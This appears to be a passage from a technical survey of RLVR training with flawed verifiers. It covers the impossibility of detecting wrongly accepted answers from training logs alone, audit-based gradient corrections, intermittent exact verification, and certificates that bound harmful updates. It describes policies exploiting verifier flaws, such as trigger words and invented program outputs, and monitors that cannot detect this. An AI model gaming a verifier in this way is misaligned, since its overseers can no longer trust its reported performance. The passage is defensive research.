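Moya and colleagues prove that checking the training logs, which doesn't require the trusted labels an audit needs, isn't guaranteed to reveal a problem. Their proof compares two worlds with the same verifier and the same untrained policy. In the first, every accepted answer is right, while in the second, some are wrong. If the random choices are also the same, both runs draw the same prompt, sample the same answer, receive the same verdict and make the same update. The next step is therefore identical, as is every later one.

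Because the two runs leave identical records, a monitor that uses only the record must give the same result in both. If it raises an alarm in 90% of runs in the second world, it also does so in 90% of runs in the first. Collecting more data from the same verifier or recording every gradient and probability doesn't change this.

The same reasoning rules out two weaker goals. Even a designer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong can't be sure of identifying them from the record. Nor can any adjustment based on the record alone guarantee fewer accepted errors without making right answers less likely. If one accepted answer is right and another is wrong, an update that helps would do harm if the two were reversed. A KL penalty has this limitation because it uses only the policy and the verdicts.

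The proofs assume that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, that the verifier never rejects a right answer, and that nothing else in the record gives evidence of correctness. The monitor would still fail without the assumption about right answers, because it would have more possible cases to tell apart.

However, the proofs require a guarantee that holds for every pattern of correctness consistent with the verdicts, including absurd ones. In practice, designers know something about the task, and Moya and colleagues accept that such knowledge can make detection possible. For example, a designer who reads the logs and finds that the policy answers every question with an opening brace can tell that something has gone wrong. The theorem is most discouraging for errors that take expertise to recognise, such as one false step in a fluent proof.

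### Trusted checks during training

Moya and colleagues also show how to use audits to correct training. An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is right. Let v be the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises the acceptance rate fastest, and w the direction that raises the probability of the accepted errors found by the audit. Ordinary training moves the parameters along v. The correction adds a push away from those errors:

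correction = −λ [w − (w·v / v·v) v]

where λ sets its strength. The second term in the brackets removes the part of w that lies along v, so the correction doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate is growing at that moment. If accepted errors become less likely while total acceptance is unaffected, accepted right answers must become more likely. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the reward's own push towards the errors. In a small simulation, the researchers tried the correction without removing that part of w, and right answers at first became less likely along with the errors.

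They then tested the correction on the digit-replacement task, where only 2.2% of answers were right after ordinary GRPO. With the correction, 97.2% were right when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% were right when they audited each accepted answer with a probability of 25%.

The result for partial audits is more interesting than the result for full audits, because the flawed verifier never rejected a right answer, so auditing everything it accepted amounts to having a perfect verifier. But the task probably suited partial audits, because the prompts invited one error, copying a hint, and the model can learn from labels on some of the copied answers to move away from the rest. If the verifier had many unrelated flaws, or a very rare one, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers might give a much poorer estimate of w.

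Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy that leaves the algorithm unchanged. They replaced the flawed verifier with an exact one on some training steps. When the flaw would have caused a plateau, using the exact verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to reduce the effect to a delay. When the trigger was "python", using it on one step in two prevented the collapse, but one in ten only slowed it.

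In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the flawed verifier's FPR still rose to 100%. The flawed verifier then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the exact steps. At a rate of one in ten, those are 50 of the 500 steps.

This probably also explains why the collapse needed more frequent checks. A model can write "Certainly" before a correct solution, but inventing a program's output replaces the arithmetic. If nine steps in a row reinforce that habit, there may be few right answers left to reward at the next exact step. So how much trusted checking a run needs depends on what the flaw encourages, which the designer may not know in advance.

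### What a certificate can guarantee

*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule, based on the verifier's signals, to determine whether to apply each update, run a second verifier, or skip the update. An applied update counts as harmful if it moves an answer's probability in the opposite direction from the update a perfect verifier would produce. The paper's certificate, a statistical guarantee based on a limited number of trusted labels, limits the share of applied updates that are harmful.

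To get it, the researchers fix a set of candidate rules, run them on separate calibration data, and only then look at the true labels. Let h be the number of harmful updates divided by the number of calibration records, and b the number of applied updates divided by the same total. A rule passes if

h − ρb + √(ln(3k/δ) / 2n) ≤ 0

where ρ is the permitted share of harmful updates, k is the number of candidate rules, n is the number of records and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. If no rule passes, the system skips every update.

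On GSM8K, with a limit of 8%, the method applied 41% of the updates, of which 7.0% were harmful, and the trained model scored 74.1%. When training applied every update, 9.1% were harmful and the model scored 70.5%. The certificate held in 57 of 60 runs across several kinds of verifier noise.

Such guarantees take many labels when the true rate is close to the limit. At the reported rates, h − ρb is about −0.0042, so n would have to exceed 110,000 for the formula to certify even a single rule with 95% confidence.

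A certificate also stops being valid when the policy's answers or the verifier change. When the researchers reused a GSM8K certificate on another set of word problems, 10.7% of the applied updates were harmful, above the 8% limit. Recalibrating on the new problems lowered the share to 7.4%. Frequent renewal during training improved the results on GSM8K. Renewing the certificate every time the policy generated new answers gave 75.3% accuracy and used 1.47 times the resources of ordinary training.

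The three-answer example shows why the certificate needs to be renewed. At the start, the verifier wrongly rejects 4% of all answers and wrongly accepts 1%, so 5% of its verdicts would lead to harmful updates. It would meet an 8% limit, but training against it ends in collapse. By t = 2, about 15% of its verdicts are wrong, and it would fail a new certification well before correctness peaks. Hu and colleagues make no claim about the final model or harm that accumulates over many updates.

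Bridgewater (2026) gives a different kind of guarantee, a bound on how well a model trained with RLVR will do on new data from the same source as its training data. This addresses the risk that the model has memorised its training questions, but not the risk that the verifier misjudged its answers to them.

A designer can also certify the trained policy directly. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a lower bound on a policy's true value after 2,000 verified episodes, and the bound was correct in 551 of 560 runs. Similarly, if a trusted checker grades 2,000 independent answers from a question-answering model, a standard calculation shows with 95% confidence that the model's true accuracy is at most 2.7 points below the measured figure. Certifying the trained policy takes far fewer labels than certifying each update at the rates above, but it can be done only after training.
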